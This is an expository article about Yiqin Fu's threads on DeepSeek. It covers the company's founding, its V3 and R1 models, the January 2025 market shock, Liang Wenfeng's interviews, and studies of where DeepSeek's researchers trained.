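# Yiqin Fu's threads on DeepSeek, its team and its rise

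## Yiqin Fu and her threads on DeepSeek

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 and at first funded it entirely through High-Flyer, the hedge fund he had co-founded. Few people outside China had heard of DeepSeek until the last week of January 2025, when alarm over its newest model caused the American chipmaker Nvidia to lose more market value in one day than any company ever had. In 2024 and early 2025, Yiqin Fu, a Stanford student of political science and law who grew up in China, wrote threads (series of linked posts) in English on the social network X about the company, its researchers and its founder. No copies or quotations of the threads have been found, so their wording, exact dates, sources and readership remain unknown.

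### Fu's background

Fu writes on her personal site that she grew up in China and spent many of her formative years in the United States and Britain. She took a degree in philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford, then held a research job with the Paul Tsai China Center, which belongs to Yale Law School, and worked for it in both New Haven and Beijing. After that she went to Stanford for a doctorate in political science.

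Fu was later a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, where she worked on American AI policy. According to Carnegie, she was by then also studying for a law degree at Stanford. Her doctoral research dealt with the political economy of technological innovation, with statistical methods as a second field. Earlier, she had been a research fellow at AI Futures and the Center for the Governance of AI, working on open-source governance. This includes what rules should apply when a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, as DeepSeek does. She also ran workshops on technology policy for technical people in Africa and Latin America. She has since left Carnegie.

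Fu writes in Chinese and English. Her Chinese pieces appear on her blog and in the Chinese edition of the Financial Times, and she posts English versions of some of them on her site. Bloomberg, Foreign Policy and The Atlantic have published her English articles, and The Journal of Legal Studies has published her academic work. Essays listed on her site's front page include one on how the fashion retailer SheIn uses data, a comparison of e-commerce in China, the United States and Britain, and a 2023 piece on changing theories of China and AI. DeepSeek was not in any of the ten titles listed there in April 2025, but she may simply have kept the subject for X.

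Neither biography mentions work at DeepSeek or High-Flyer, or experience building large models, so she appears to have written as an outsider. But she could read what Liang and his staff had told the Chinese press without waiting for a translation. This was an advantage in 2024, when much of the company's history was available mainly in Chinese.

### From a hedge fund to a price war

High-Flyer is a quantitative fund, which trades on the output of statistical models. *Deepseek*, an article in the Chinese technology and policy newsletter ChinaTalk, ranks it among the top four such funds in China and puts its last valuation at $8 billion. *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, a commentary from Stanford's institute for international studies (FSI), says the fund already used AI to make its trading decisions. High-Flyer therefore had the money and some of the skills for AI research.

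It also had chips. Fortune (2025), drawing on the Financial Times, reports that Liang began buying thousands of Nvidia graphics processors, the main chips used to train AI models, in 2021. A business partner remembered "this very nerdy guy with a terrible hairstyle" who talked of building a cluster of 10,000 of them and could not explain why, beyond saying that it would change the game. The partner thought only giants like ByteDance and Alibaba could do that. American export controls on advanced chips took effect in October 2022, so Liang had started buying while Chinese buyers could still legally get the best ones.

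In April 2023 High-Flyer announced that it would build its own large model. The announcement included a line that High-Flyer credited to the film director François Truffaut, "Be insanely ambitious, and insanely sincere," though the English translator could not trace the quotation. The next month Liang gave his first public interview in more than a decade of business, to the Chinese outlet Waves. He said in Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023) that the planned models had no direct connection with trading or finance, so the fund had created a new company for them, DeepSeek.

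By the time DeepSeek existed, its founder, Liang, had been accumulating hardware for two years and had given the work a separate firm and a public launch. English accounts often call DeepSeek a side project, and Stanford FSI uses the phrase for its beginnings in 2023. The phrase fits Liang's chip buying in 2021, which his acquaintances took for a hobby, but it fits the company rather badly because it suggests that a few traders with idle machines stumbled on a good model.

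What does seem unusual is how little the new company needed customers. ChinaTalk describes a firm that lived wholly on High-Flyer's money, had no plans to raise more, and put basic technology ahead of commercial products. It had also committed itself to publishing all its models as open weights: it releases the learned parameters, and anyone with enough hardware can run them. (The funding arrangement has since changed. By June 2026 DeepSeek was taking new money in a round that Liang himself led, as reported by Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*.)

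DeepSeek had its first big effect on its industry in 2024, when it released a language model, V2, and charged developers so little to use it that competitors cut their own prices. That July, Liang told Waves that the company had never set out to disrupt anyone and that "it just happened by accident", in the translation MR Online published.

DeepSeek could charge so little partly for technical reasons. While a language model writes, it keeps in memory a record of every token, or fragment of a word, it has processed. With long texts and many users, these records fill the chip's memory and limit how many people one machine can serve. DeepSeek's engineers found a way to compress the records, which they named multi-head latent attention and first used in V2. *How DeepSeek Did It*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, puts the record for the later V3 generation at 70 kilobytes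 per token, compared with 328 for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 and 516 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. V3 uses about a seventh of Llama's memory per token, so the same hardware can hold far more conversations at once. High-Flyer could also have been subsidising the price, but the low price was not by itself evidence of a subsidy.

### V3, R1 and 27 January 2025

V3, the company's next general model, came out in December 2024. Training took 2,788,000 hours on H800 chips, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market, at an estimated cost of $5,576,000, the number that most people now associate with DeepSeek. The software developer Simon Willison called the cost by far the most interesting detail of the release at the time. Meta had used 30,840,000 hours for Llama 3.1 405B, eleven times as many. V3's benchmark results were comparable with those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the strongest American models.

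Dividing the dollars by the hours gives exactly two dollars an hour. The famous figure is therefore an assumed rent for the chips during training, and doesn't include what DeepSeek spent to arrive at a model worth training. *How DeepSeek Did It* lists what sceptics found missing: salaries, the acquisition and labelling of data, failed runs, and the rest of research and development. The comparison in hours is more reliable because it doesn't depend on an assumed rent. But much of the saving comes from a difference in design, since V3 has more parameters in total than Llama but uses only a small share of them on any one token.

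Another detail in V3's technical documentation drew less attention. In the last stage of training, the developers had distilled V3 from the "DeepSeek-R1 series of models", meaning that they trained it on the outputs of models that were better at reasoning. So DeepSeek was already using some form of R1 internally in December.

The public version of R1 followed on 20 January 2025. It is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in many written steps before answering. DeepSeek built it on V3 and again released the weights. That month Liang also appeared on Chinese state television at a symposium on government policy, looking conspicuously young among the officials, academics and state-company heads. *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, a Reuters profile on Fidelity's site, described the invitation as a sign of the company's new standing. DeepSeek's free assistant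 was climbing the download charts, and it reached first place in Apple's American app store over the weekend of 25 and 26 January.

On Monday the 27th, the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 3%, Lim (2025) reported the next morning in *DeepSeek isn’t China’s only new AI model*. Nvidia fell 17%. According to *Chinese AI Model Shocks the World* (2025), an article in the journal Engineering, that took $589 billion off its value, the largest one-day loss on record. Electricity companies' shares fell too. Shares in Constellation Energy, which owns more nuclear plants than any other American company, fell by a fifth. Investors had expected data centres to buy a great deal of power, and DeepSeek's cheap model made them doubt it.

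Nvidia's shares rose about 9% on Tuesday, according to Stanford FSI. They had fallen 17%, so the rebound recovered a little under half of the loss and left them nearly a tenth below Friday's price.

Accounts disagree about what set off Monday's fall. The Engineering article names the reasoning model, Reuters names the free assistant, and Lim writes of a model that DeepSeek unveiled "over the weekend", although R1 had been available for a week by then. The cost estimate had been public for a month. Very little of what frightened investors on Monday was new, so the most likely trigger is the app's popularity, which drew wider attention to what specialists already knew. If so, the size of the fall reflects how many people were hearing of DeepSeek for the first time, and is poor evidence of how good R1 was.

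Lim also describes the company as competing with OpenAI at a fraction of its budget. If that claim is based on the $5.6 million figure, it compares the cost of renting chips for one training run with OpenAI's entire budget. That run produced V3, the model R1 was built on.

### How English readers learned about the team

Even in China, the AI community rarely mentioned DeepSeek before December 2024, according to Schneider, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *DeepSeek*, another ChinaTalk article, which translates notes from a closed meeting of Chinese researchers and investors held the day before the crash. "Rarely" looks too strong, given the price war. MR Online introduces the July 2024 interview by saying that V2 had "catapulted" the company to fame, and firms that had just cut their prices because of DeepSeek presumably talked about it. Perhaps both accounts are right, but about different people: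 firms that sold models knew DeepSeek as a competitor on price, while researchers did not yet rank it among the leading laboratories.

After the crash, people wanted an explanation, and there already was one: a founder more interested in research than in profit had hired very young people from Chinese universities and let them follow their curiosity. English readers could find this account in several places outside X. ChinaTalk had translated and annotated the July 2024 interview, and had called DeepSeek "the Chinese AI lab to watch" when it still kept a low profile. The English-language business site KrASIA reported that the memory-saving method had begun as one young researcher's personal interest, and that many recruits had never trained a model before they joined. *DeepSeek harnesses links with Chinese universities in talent war*, in Times Higher Education, described a team of current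 students and recent graduates from universities such as Tsinghua and Peking.

The wide circulation of this account doesn't show how widely Fu's posts spread. A thread on X can shape a newsletter writer's or reporter's article without being mentioned in it, or it can go largely unread. The Carnegie Endowment notes that The Economist and MIT Technology Review have quoted her, but it doesn't say on what subject, so this isn't evidence that journalists had picked up the threads.

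These retellings also provide little independent confirmation. KrASIA takes the story of the young researcher from Liang, Times Higher Education supports its description of the team with a passage from one of his interviews, and Stanford FSI uses the July 2024 interview to describe his strategy. Fidelity's Reuters profile notes that Liang did not reply to an interview request and counts only two interviews he had given to the media, both to Waves. Some outlets found other sources, and KrASIA includes a staff physicist's description of the work, but the stories repeated across publications in February 2025 often came from Liang's description of his own company.

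## What Liang Wenfeng said in his interviews

Liang gave two interviews before 2025, both to Yu Lili of Waves, a sub-brand of the Chinese business outlet 36Kr. Waves published them on 23 May 2023, the month DeepSeek got its name, and on 17 July 2024, two months after V2 came out. Reporters found little newer material in January 2025, and most people who quoted Liang in the week of the crash used remarks at least six months old. On the day of the crash, CGTN (2025), the English-language channel of Chinese state television, introduced him to foreign readers with translated extracts from Waves.

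ChinaTalk published its translation of the 2024 interview that November, and a translator who signs as Cosmia Nebula translated both interviews into English. The translators call the outlet Waves, DarkWaves or An Yong (its Chinese name), and many journalists credit 36Kr instead, so a reader could easily think Liang spoke to several publications.

Two later articles also misdate the second interview, which took place in July 2024. ChinaTalk puts it in November 2024, and the jobs site eFinancialCareers puts it "late last year". Both probably mistook the translation's date for the interview's. Liang was talking about the people who made V2, but a reader who believes he spoke in November will assume he meant the team then finishing V3.

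### Recruits without experience

In his 2023 interview with Waves, Liang mostly described practices at his hedge fund, High-Flyer. He said it filled its core technical jobs mainly with new graduates and people a year or two out of university. He thought an experienced person says at once how a thing should be done, while a beginner has to keep working it out and may find an answer that fits the present case. For example, one of High-Flyer's two main salespeople had previously traded in German machinery, and the other had written software for a brokerage. Liang admitted that they got nothing done in their first year, so the method also needs an owner who will pay beginners for a year without results.

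Yu asked Liang whether he would recruit from OpenAI or Facebook's lab. Liang said that hiring experienced people made sense for short-term goals. Over a longer period, he said, ability, creativity and love of the work mattered more, and China had plenty of people with those qualities.

In 2024, Liang said that the people who built DeepSeek's V2 model were mostly new graduates of top universities, doctoral students in their fourth or fifth year, and people who had graduated a few years before. He said that none of them had come back from overseas and that "they are all local", in ChinaTalk's translation. He said the world's fifty best researchers might not be in China, but he hoped DeepSeek could train such people itself.

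Liang said High-Flyer had no performance targets and no written company culture. He described DeepSeek as "entirely bottom-up". People chose their own problems, recruited interested colleagues, and used the training cluster without needing approval. A young researcher got the idea for V2's memory-saving method after reviewing how earlier designs had developed, and DeepSeek then formed a team that spent months making it work. Liang says the company directs resources from the top once an idea shows promise, so management directed this project for most of its duration, even though it is his favourite example of free curiosity.

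### Imitation, money and chips

Yu raised the common belief that Americans invent and Chinese companies apply. Liang did not dispute it as a description of the past. He said that for thirty years Chinese technology firms had waited at home for better hardware and software to arrive every eighteen months, and had forgotten that a mostly Western community was doing the work. In his view, "the real gap is the difference between originality and imitation", rather than the year or two by which people said China was behind in AI.

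Liang blamed habits formed in a particular economic period. In 2023 he had argued that innovation is expensive and wasteful, so it comes only once an economy is rich enough. In 2024 he recalled that in the 1990s, when his father taught primary school in a small city in Guangdong, parents would come to the house and say that studying was useless because there was so much money to make without it. He said they had since changed their minds. He also said Chinese companies now had the profits to pay for research but lacked confidence and knowledge of how to organise talented people.

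Liang also estimated that China's best models needed twice the computing power of the world's best because their architecture and training methods were weaker, and that the gap doubled again, to four times, because they learned less from the same data. The estimate is rough, but it shows that he already thought of originality partly as a way to save compute.

On fundraising, Liang told Yu, "Money has never been the problem for us," and said the problem was the ban on shipments of advanced chips. "Never" is hard to reconcile with the 2023 interview, when he was looking for funders and had found venture capitalists wary of research that would not make money soon. According to LabIndex's *DeepSeek Before V4* (2026), an English summary of a Chinese article, Liang met investors briefly in 2023 and proposed a cap on their returns, and none of them invested. DeepSeek's independence from outside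 capital was a principle, but it also resulted from investors rejecting his terms. High-Flyer could cover DeepSeek's costs at their 2024 scale, but that does not mean money had never been a problem.

### From Chinese into English

Some of Liang's remarks were repeated accurately elsewhere. *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI*, on the University of Technology Sydney's site, words the line about money and chips differently but keeps its meaning. Other remarks were exaggerated as they were repeated.

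The best example is a compliment that Liang was asked to respond to. In May 2024, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, wrote that DeepSeek had hired some "inscrutable wizards who can deeply understand CUDA", Nvidia's system for programming its chips. Waves translated this into Chinese but left out the part about chips, and ChinaTalk's translators, working from the Chinese, got "a group of unfathomable geniuses". KrASIA then printed "unfathomable geniuses" as Clark's description of the team behind V3, a model that came out seven months after he wrote. Clark had praised a few people's skill at low-level programming, but he was now quoted as calling the whole team geniuses. Cosmia Nebula went back to Clark's newsletter and restored his words.

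Smaller shifts affect the account of the team:

- Liang's late-stage doctoral students are "PhD candidates" in ChinaTalk's version and "doctoral interns" in KrASIA's. Interns seems the better reading, since KrASIA names three core authors of the company's mathematics model who did the research during doctoral internships.
- ChinaTalk has staff using chips "at any time", while Cosmia Nebula has them using as many as they like, with "no cap". At a company short of chips, the difference is considerable.
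- The contrast with rival laboratories that "splurged on returnees" comes from ChinaTalk's introduction. Liang said only that V2 had none.
- The South China Morning Post has Liang saying in May 2023 that most of DeepSeek's developers were new or recent graduates. He was describing High-Flyer's core technical staff, and DeepSeek had barely begun to hire.

Liang's "all local" remark about V2 was exaggerated more than his others. The Nigerian newspaper BusinessDay quotes an X user, DaiWW, who looked at the research team's résumés and concluded that none of its members had studied or worked abroad. That claim covers a whole department, while Liang was speaking about one model. BusinessDay went on to conclude that Chinese universities had caught up with American ones. DaiWW is not Fu, and without the text of Fu's threads there is no way to tell which of Liang's remarks she used, or whether she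 applied "all local" only to V2.

### What other people confirm

However accurate the translation, Liang was describing his own company to people he wanted to hire. In 2023 he said that DeepSeek needed more staff. In 2024 Yu asked how a company that avoided publicity could be the first choice of AI researchers, and Liang answered that it worked on the hardest problems, which could also attract recruits. Waves presented him admiringly, as an idealist who put right and wrong before profit and loss. Yu did press him on money, but when Liang claimed that anyone could use the cluster without approval, Yu did not ask what happened when two people wanted the same chips.

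Yu had, however, talked to others. Yu brings up the story of the young researcher and the flexible use of chips as things Yu had heard, and Liang then confirms them. Colleagues had told Yu that the office's central meeting rooms have doors on both sides to leave room for chance encounters. These accounts provide some corroboration, though much of it evidently came from inside the company.

Reporters found a young team, but a larger and less improvised one than Liang's remarks suggest. The South China Morning Post checked the names on V3's technical report against career sites and spoke to former employees. The report credits 150 researchers and engineers, plus 31 people working on data automation. High-Flyer had assembled nearly 100 AI engineers by the time DeepSeek opened, according to KrASIA, and Liang had told Waves that the fund would lend the new company some of its people. A new graduate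 who joined in 2023 therefore had colleagues who had been running large clusters for years.

Liang said he hired for passion and curiosity, but DeepSeek's outside collaborators told KrASIA that competition results weighed heavily and that anything below a gold medal usually ruled a candidate out. Both may be true if DeepSeek used medals to decide whom to consider and curiosity to choose among the medallists, but then it was choosing unusual people from a very conventional elite. ChinaTalk describes the company's preference for people born around 1998, with at most five years' experience, as similar to that of other Chinese AI laboratories. If those laboratories hired the same sort of people, youth cannot be what set DeepSeek apart.

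The claim of a flat hierarchy has better support. LabIndex reports that by early 2026 the research team of a little over a hundred had only two levels, Liang and everyone else, and that most weekly meetings were open to other groups. According to the same account, DeepSeek hired almost no experienced professionals before 2025. But Liang also attended every team's meetings and had no deputy. Researchers may have had both great freedom and a founder at their meetings who understood their work, and it is hard to know how much each contributed to DeepSeek's results. None of these accounts confirms that staff could use chips without limit.

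### The investor meeting of 2026

In July 2026 a document began to circulate online that appeared to record Liang talking to investors for four hours during DeepSeek's first outside funding round. Zhang, in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed it, and Bloomberg had not verified it. But Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, cited people familiar with the matter who said that DeepSeek suspended its next round partly because Liang was frustrated by the online reports. He would hardly have been so frustrated by a pure invention, so the document is probably based on a real meeting.

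Even so, not every sentence is necessarily his. The Low Down, a newsletter from the firm Momentum Works, translated part of the question session, including an exchange about catching up with the "MILES/office level" in coding. An editor's note describes Miles as DeepSeek's own training software, but speech-recognition software more likely misheard the names of two Anthropic models, Mythos and Opus. If so, Liang was candidly telling investors that DeepSeek could be fairly certain of matching Opus but could not promise to match Mythos, and the English version loses that admission.

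The accounts agree on the main point. Zhang quotes Liang as saying that "the biggest gap between us and the US lies in resources", and that differences in talent, models and applications all follow from computing power. Liang was already complaining about chips in 2024, but his view of capital has changed. He said then that capital was "definitely not" what Chinese innovation lacked, and that more investment did not mean more innovation. Now he lists lower investment among China's disadvantages, and says DeepSeek could not train a model as large as the biggest American ones even if it spent all its new money on computing.

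Liang's diagnosis changed partly because the question did. In 2024 Yu asked why Chinese companies had not invented more. A lack of confidence is a reasonable explanation for that, but it doesn't determine how large a model a company can train. The audience had also changed. A speech about originality appeals to young researchers, while a shortage of chips gives investors a good reason to provide money. That doesn't make either explanation false, but each also helped Liang win over the people he was addressing.

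Liang's figures have also reversed. In 2024 he described a fourfold handicap, but in Zhang's account he now says DeepSeek gets comparable results with a twentieth of the American companies' computing power, 12 to 18 months later. The two figures measure different things. Methods improve for everyone over a year, so a laboratory that arrives later needs less compute to get the same results. The second figure therefore doesn't show by itself that DeepSeek overtook American laboratories in efficiency.

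Liang is still confident in Chinese talent. He told the investors that any shortage would pass in two or three years, as shortages of web developers and pilots had. Fan and Li report that he also remains committed to open models and to putting research ahead of quick revenue. In 2024 he had called the team DeepSeek's moat, its protection against competitors. In the 2026 transcript, he names the team's stability as the company's one essential interest. He had reason to stress this, since LabIndex lists several core researchers who had left by early 2026, including Guo Daya, a core author of R1.

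Liang's account of free exploration has become more complicated. He still describes open-ended research as a lucky dip that anyone can try, but adds that it needs very few chips. This makes his earlier promise of free access to the cluster more believable, though less generous than it sounded. He also said that about half of the core researchers were labelling data, because high-quality labels cost too much to buy on the American scale. He said assigned work should ideally take no more than half of anyone's time, and that he had begun to build a proper hierarchy in some departments because they now needed one. When an investor asked whether DeepSeek was modelled on Bell Labs, the research laboratory of the old American telephone monopoly, Liang answered that DeepSeek had copied nobody and, unlike Bell Labs, had to support itself financially. In 2023, by contrast, he had told Waves that he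 probably could not find a commercial reason for the work.

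## Where DeepSeek's researchers were trained

People who repeat Liang's remark that the makers of V2 were "all local" often add that they were young and had studied in China, but a person can fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others. Pan Zizheng, who worked on DeepSeek's vision-language model VL2, earned a first degree at Harbin Institute of Technology and a doctorate at Monash University in Australia. Pan therefore studied in China but isn't local in Liang's sense.

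The claims that DeepSeek's researchers are young, Chinese-educated and domestically trained each need different evidence. When Liang and ChinaTalk call DeepSeek's recruits "young", they mean something like a recent graduate with at most five years of work, so checking this requires birth or graduation dates. A Chinese-educated researcher has at least one degree from a university in China, which a CV will normally show. A domestically trained researcher has done all their recorded study and work at institutions in China. This is by far the hardest claim to establish, because a single year as a visiting student in California makes it false, and a short CV may omit that year. Returnees like Pan, who studied or worked abroad and came back, are often Chinese-educated but never domestically trained.

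### What the affiliation records count

Most of the numbers in circulation come from *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025), which collected the 223 names on five DeepSeek papers, from the company's first language model in January 2024 to R1 a year later. Zegart and Johnston looked the names up in OpenAlex, a catalogue of research publications, and reconstructed each author's career from the institutions listed over the years. They could examine 211 people this way, but ten had no institution on record, which left 201.

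Of the 201 researchers, 111 (55%) had only been at Chinese institutions, and 49, about a quarter, had been at an American one. The other 90 without purely Chinese records include those 49 and at least 41 who had been at a foreign institution but never an American one. Of the 49 who had been at an American institution, 31 stayed for a single year.

The study's summary wording is stronger than its data. According to Stanford HAI's *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base* (2025), a brief by the same two researchers, nearly all of the team had some Chinese education or training, and over half "never left China" to study or work. "Nearly all" refers to 197 people with at least one past or current affiliation to a Chinese institution. An affiliation can be a job, so someone who earned every degree abroad and then worked in China would count. "Never left" means that the catalogue lists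 no foreign institution for that person. It could easily miss a master's degree in London that produced no publication, or two years at an American software company.

The study lists Hong Kong separately from China in its career paths, so researchers with Hong Kong doctorates are probably excluded from the domestic group, though few people would call them returnees from overseas.

The V3 paper lists 197 people, about a quarter of whom annotated data or worked in business and compliance rather than research. Many in this group have no reason to publish anything else, so a publication catalogue is a poor guide to where they studied.

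### Careers that seem to belong to someone else

Gaps in the records make the team look more domestic than it is, but another error has the opposite effect and seems larger among the central researchers.

Zegart and Johnston describe Liang as moving between China and the United States several times during his career. According to College Towns' *Where Did the DeepSeek Team Go to University?*, which relied on public biographies, he took both his degrees at Zhejiang University. The affiliation records place Guo Daya, a core author of R1, in Britain twice and at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York State. According to College Towns, Guo took his first degree and doctorate at Sun Yat-sen University, the doctorate in a joint programme with Microsoft Research Asia. That laboratory is in Beijing, but the records link Guo to "Microsoft Research (United Kingdom)", so at least one of the British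 periods may be a clerical mistake about the branch of Microsoft.

The other oddities seem to come from confusing people who share a name. Many Chinese names become identical in Latin letters, so matching papers to people in a catalogue involves guesswork. The American institutions in the study's list include Boston Children's Hospital, the drug companies Pfizer and Amgen, and a manufacturer of fuel cells. Li Jiashi is listed as having spent time at Hoshi University, a school of pharmacy in Tokyo. Fifteen authors had a current American affiliation in 2025. A few could be former interns who had moved on, but Wang Peiyi, another core contributor to R1, is also recorded as having gone to the United States and stayed.

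This matters for Liang's "all local" claim about V2. Zegart and Johnston call the 31 people credited on all five papers the Key Team, and since V2 is one of the five, all 31 worked on it. The records show that 14 of the 28 members with known affiliations spent time outside China, which would contradict Liang's claim if the records are right. The study names 11 of the 14, and College Towns found degrees for seven of those: Liang, Guo, Wang, Xie Zhenda, Zhu Qihao, Shao Zhihong and Song Junxiao. All the degrees are from mainland universities except Song's doctorate, which is from Hong Kong. If the six with only mainland degrees never went abroad, the domestic share of the Key Team rises from 14 of 28 to 20 of 28.

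A list of degrees omits visits, so Zhu may have spent time as a student at Carnegie Mellon, and Shao at the University of Michigan, as their recorded links to those universities suggest. The biographies are therefore good evidence that these people earned their degrees in China, but weaker evidence that they trained only there. Still, the biographies make it hard to treat the fourteen as proof that Liang was wrong.

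College Towns also went through the 18 core contributors to R1 and found where 12 of them had studied. Eleven had listed only mainland universities, and the twelfth was Song. Most of these universities were well known, such as Peking, Tsinghua and Beihang, although Zhang Haowei attended the Heilongjiang Institute of Engineering before Wuhan University. Liu Zijun, an R1 contributor outside the core list who later left, had been a visiting doctoral student at Stanford. Among VL2's contributors, College Towns found that Pan had a doctorate from Monash and Liu Xingchao had one from the University of Texas at Austin. So the claim that nobody on DeepSeek's research staff had studied abroad is false, but the narrower claim about R1's core contributors holds for everyone whose education is known, if Hong Kong counts as China.

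Some of DeepSeek's domestically trained researchers had ties to American research. Guo did a joint doctorate with Microsoft Research Asia, which belongs to an American company, and Xie interned there. Several of the academics who supervised or worked with the team had trained abroad, though most had not, a finding that College Towns describes as surprising.

Merged records also cast doubt on Zegart and Johnston's finding that the authors with American affiliations were among the most accomplished in the group. They report that the nine who spent five years or more in the United States averaged 4,541 citations each. One of these authors had ties to the University of Southern California going back to 2007, which would be unusual at a company that hired new graduates. When a catalogue merges a young engineer's record with that of a senior professor of the same name, it adds both a foreign career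 and a long list of cited papers. These errors would link American experience to citations even if nobody at DeepSeek had learned anything in America. Some of the link may well be real, but we can't tell how much from these data.

### The update of June 2026

Johnston and Zegart repeated the exercise in an update for the Hoover Institution, adding the papers on V3.2 (December 2025) and V4 (April 2026).

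| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55.2%) | 145 (53.5%) |
| Any American affiliation | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |
| Domestic share of all authors, lowest to highest possible | 50–60% | 41–65% |

According to the update, the earlier findings hold and most have "sharpened". But the domestic share fell slightly and the American share grew. Neither change is large enough to mean much, given the quality of the records.

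The table's last row allows for missing data. The 53.5% for 2026 excludes 85 authors whose affiliations were unknown. The share among all 356 authors would be 41% (145 people) if none of those 85 were domestically trained, and 65% (230 people) if all of them were. So the update's data alone don't establish that more than half of the authors have wholly Chinese careers. In 2025 only 22 people were missing, so the possible range was about 10 percentage points wide, compared with 24 in 2026.

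Neither extreme is likely. The ten authors without affiliations in 2025 averaged 4.4 publications and fewer than nine citations, so the study reasonably assumed they were early in their careers. Recruits who joined DeepSeek straight from a Chinese university have had little time to work elsewhere. If the 85 are similar, the true share is probably somewhat above 53.5%, even before correcting for namesakes.

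The update counts only 10 of the 31 people credited on all seven papers as domestically trained, but that figure may be unreliable. If it were sound, it would point to a core with international experience within a mostly Chinese-trained staff. Anyone on all seven papers was also on the first five, and 31 people were credited on all of those too. They must be the same 31 people, unless the count was changed by a stricter rule for including authors, which the update mentions. In 2025, fourteen of them had purely Chinese records, so at least four have since gained a foreign affiliation. Four of DeepSeek's longest-serving researchers could have taken jobs abroad within fourteen months, but it seems likelier that the catalogue now attributes some papers to different people. The update also puts the group's median citation count a year earlier at roughly 700, compared with 501 in the original study,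 which again suggests that the underlying records have changed.

### Age and experience

OpenAlex has no birth dates, and College Towns lists the staff's degrees without years, so these data don't show how old anyone is. The evidence for a young team is still mostly Liang's own statements and reports about whom the company preferred to hire.

Zegart and Johnston also conclude from citation counts that DeepSeek's researchers were "not so green after all". Members of DeepSeek's Key Team had a median of 501 citations, against 338 for the 265 people credited on the document describing OpenAI's reasoning model o1.

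That comparison is between DeepSeek's most established authors and everyone on OpenAI's list. With the full lists, DeepSeek's median is lower, at 249. The two groups have similar h-indexes, with a median of 7 at DeepSeek and 6 at OpenAI. A researcher's h-index is the largest number h for which they have h papers with at least h citations each. DeepSeek's typical author therefore had about as solid a publication record as OpenAI's. This is fair evidence that the team were not novices, though namesakes inflate DeepSeek's record by an unknown amount.

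High citation counts aren't evidence against the researchers' youth, because a doctoral student in machine learning can collect hundreds of citations before a first job, and working on a famous model brings many more. Median citations across the author pool rose from 249 to 681 in the year to June 2026, partly, according to the update, because other researchers quickly took up DeepSeek's own 2025 work. The counts therefore reflect the company's success as well as the experience its staff brought to it.

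Descriptions of DeepSeek's team as experienced and as inexperienced can also both be correct, because "experience" can mean a research record or time in industry. The WIRED article that UTS reprinted cites the Chinese outlet QbitAI for a description of recruits who had published in leading journals and won awards at international conferences, but had not worked in industry. I would expect this disagreement about a company that hires the best doctoral students straight from university.

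### From 160 people towards 1,000

The studies cover paper authors, many of whom have left DeepSeek or never held permanent jobs there. Liang put the team at 160 people in early 2025, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Unicorn DeepSeek Is on the Hunt for 150 Engineers* (2026). In June 2026 a person close to the company told the Chinese outlet Ifeng Tech (2026) that the staff had never exceeded 200, with more than half working on algorithms. If the staff never exceeded 200, at least 156 of the 356 authors had left, or had been interns or outside collaborators.

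Researchers who leave DeepSeek are still named on its papers. College Towns lists six contributors to R1 who had left, including Luo Fuli, one of the 31 on Zegart and Johnston's Key Team. Guo left later. So the core group's unchanged size in the 2026 update doesn't show that DeepSeek kept its core researchers, which Liang told investors was what he most needed to do.

On 25 June 2026 DeepSeek announced that it wanted to "at least double the size of every department". It advertised 33 kinds of job, from deep learning research to product management, all open to interns. Ifeng Tech called it the company's largest public recruitment so far. The announcement was close in tone to Liang's earlier remarks to Waves. Xu (2026) reported in *DeepSeek on hiring spree* that the company said it "never sought geniuses" and gave newcomers its most important tasks directly.

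The next campaign shifted the emphasis to engineering. On 7 September Cui Tianyi advertised about 150 openings at once. Cui leads the team building DeepSeek's "harness", the software that turns a model into an agent able to carry out tasks, and was looking mainly for engineers with two to ten years' experience. Tao (2026) pointed out in *DeepSeek to hire 150 engineers as AI race shifts to systems, applications* that every job was in engineering and none in AI research. Cui explained that the company had to upgrade or rewrite the systems behind its models because data, machines, training runs, users and requests were all growing so fast.

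DeepSeek is still open to beginners. Yicai's fuller Chinese report adds that Cui also welcomed new graduates and people with under two years' experience, and would relax the requirements for outstanding candidates. Liang favored inexperienced people for work that requires finding new answers. Keeping a service running for more than a hundred million users is a different job, and it helps to have someone who has already seen a large system fail.

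Still, the company now puts experienced people in charge of important projects. Chow (2026) reports in *DeepSeek adds former Jane Street engineer to harness team* that Cui joined in March 2026 after nearly nine years at the American trading firm Jane Street in Hong Kong and four at a trading company Cui had co-founded. By contrast, Liang once described one or two years of work experience as typical of his core technical staff at High-Flyer.

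How far the expansion will go is less certain. 白鲸实验室's *DeepSeek今年将扩招到1000人* (2026) cites an unnamed investor who said DeepSeek aims to have 1,000 staff by the end of 2026. That would make it about as large as its rival Zhipu, which had 883 employees according to its 2025 prospectus, and much larger than Moonshot, the maker of the Kimi models, which has about 300. In late October, Ifeng Tech again cited people who said the team was growing fast, and reported that DeepSeek was telling investors it planned to hire on a large scale. DeepSeek has not published a current headcount.

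If DeepSeek's staff doubled from 200 to 400, the people who built V3 and R1 would be a minority, given how many have left. If it grew to 1,000, they would be fewer than one in five, and readers would learn very little about who works there now from a description of the team based on its papers from 2024 and early 2025.

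## What one company shows about China's AI capabilities

Fu had written about Chinese talent before DeepSeek existed, though not in connection with AI. In *The Unintended Consequences of China Leapfrogging to Mobile Internet*, Fu (2021) asked why the Chinese-language web held so little substantial writing. She blamed the phone apps where most Chinese people read and post, and wrote that the cause was "most certainly not a lack of talent". Search engines could not index articles on WeChat, so a careful essay became hard to find within a day and few people had a reason to write one.

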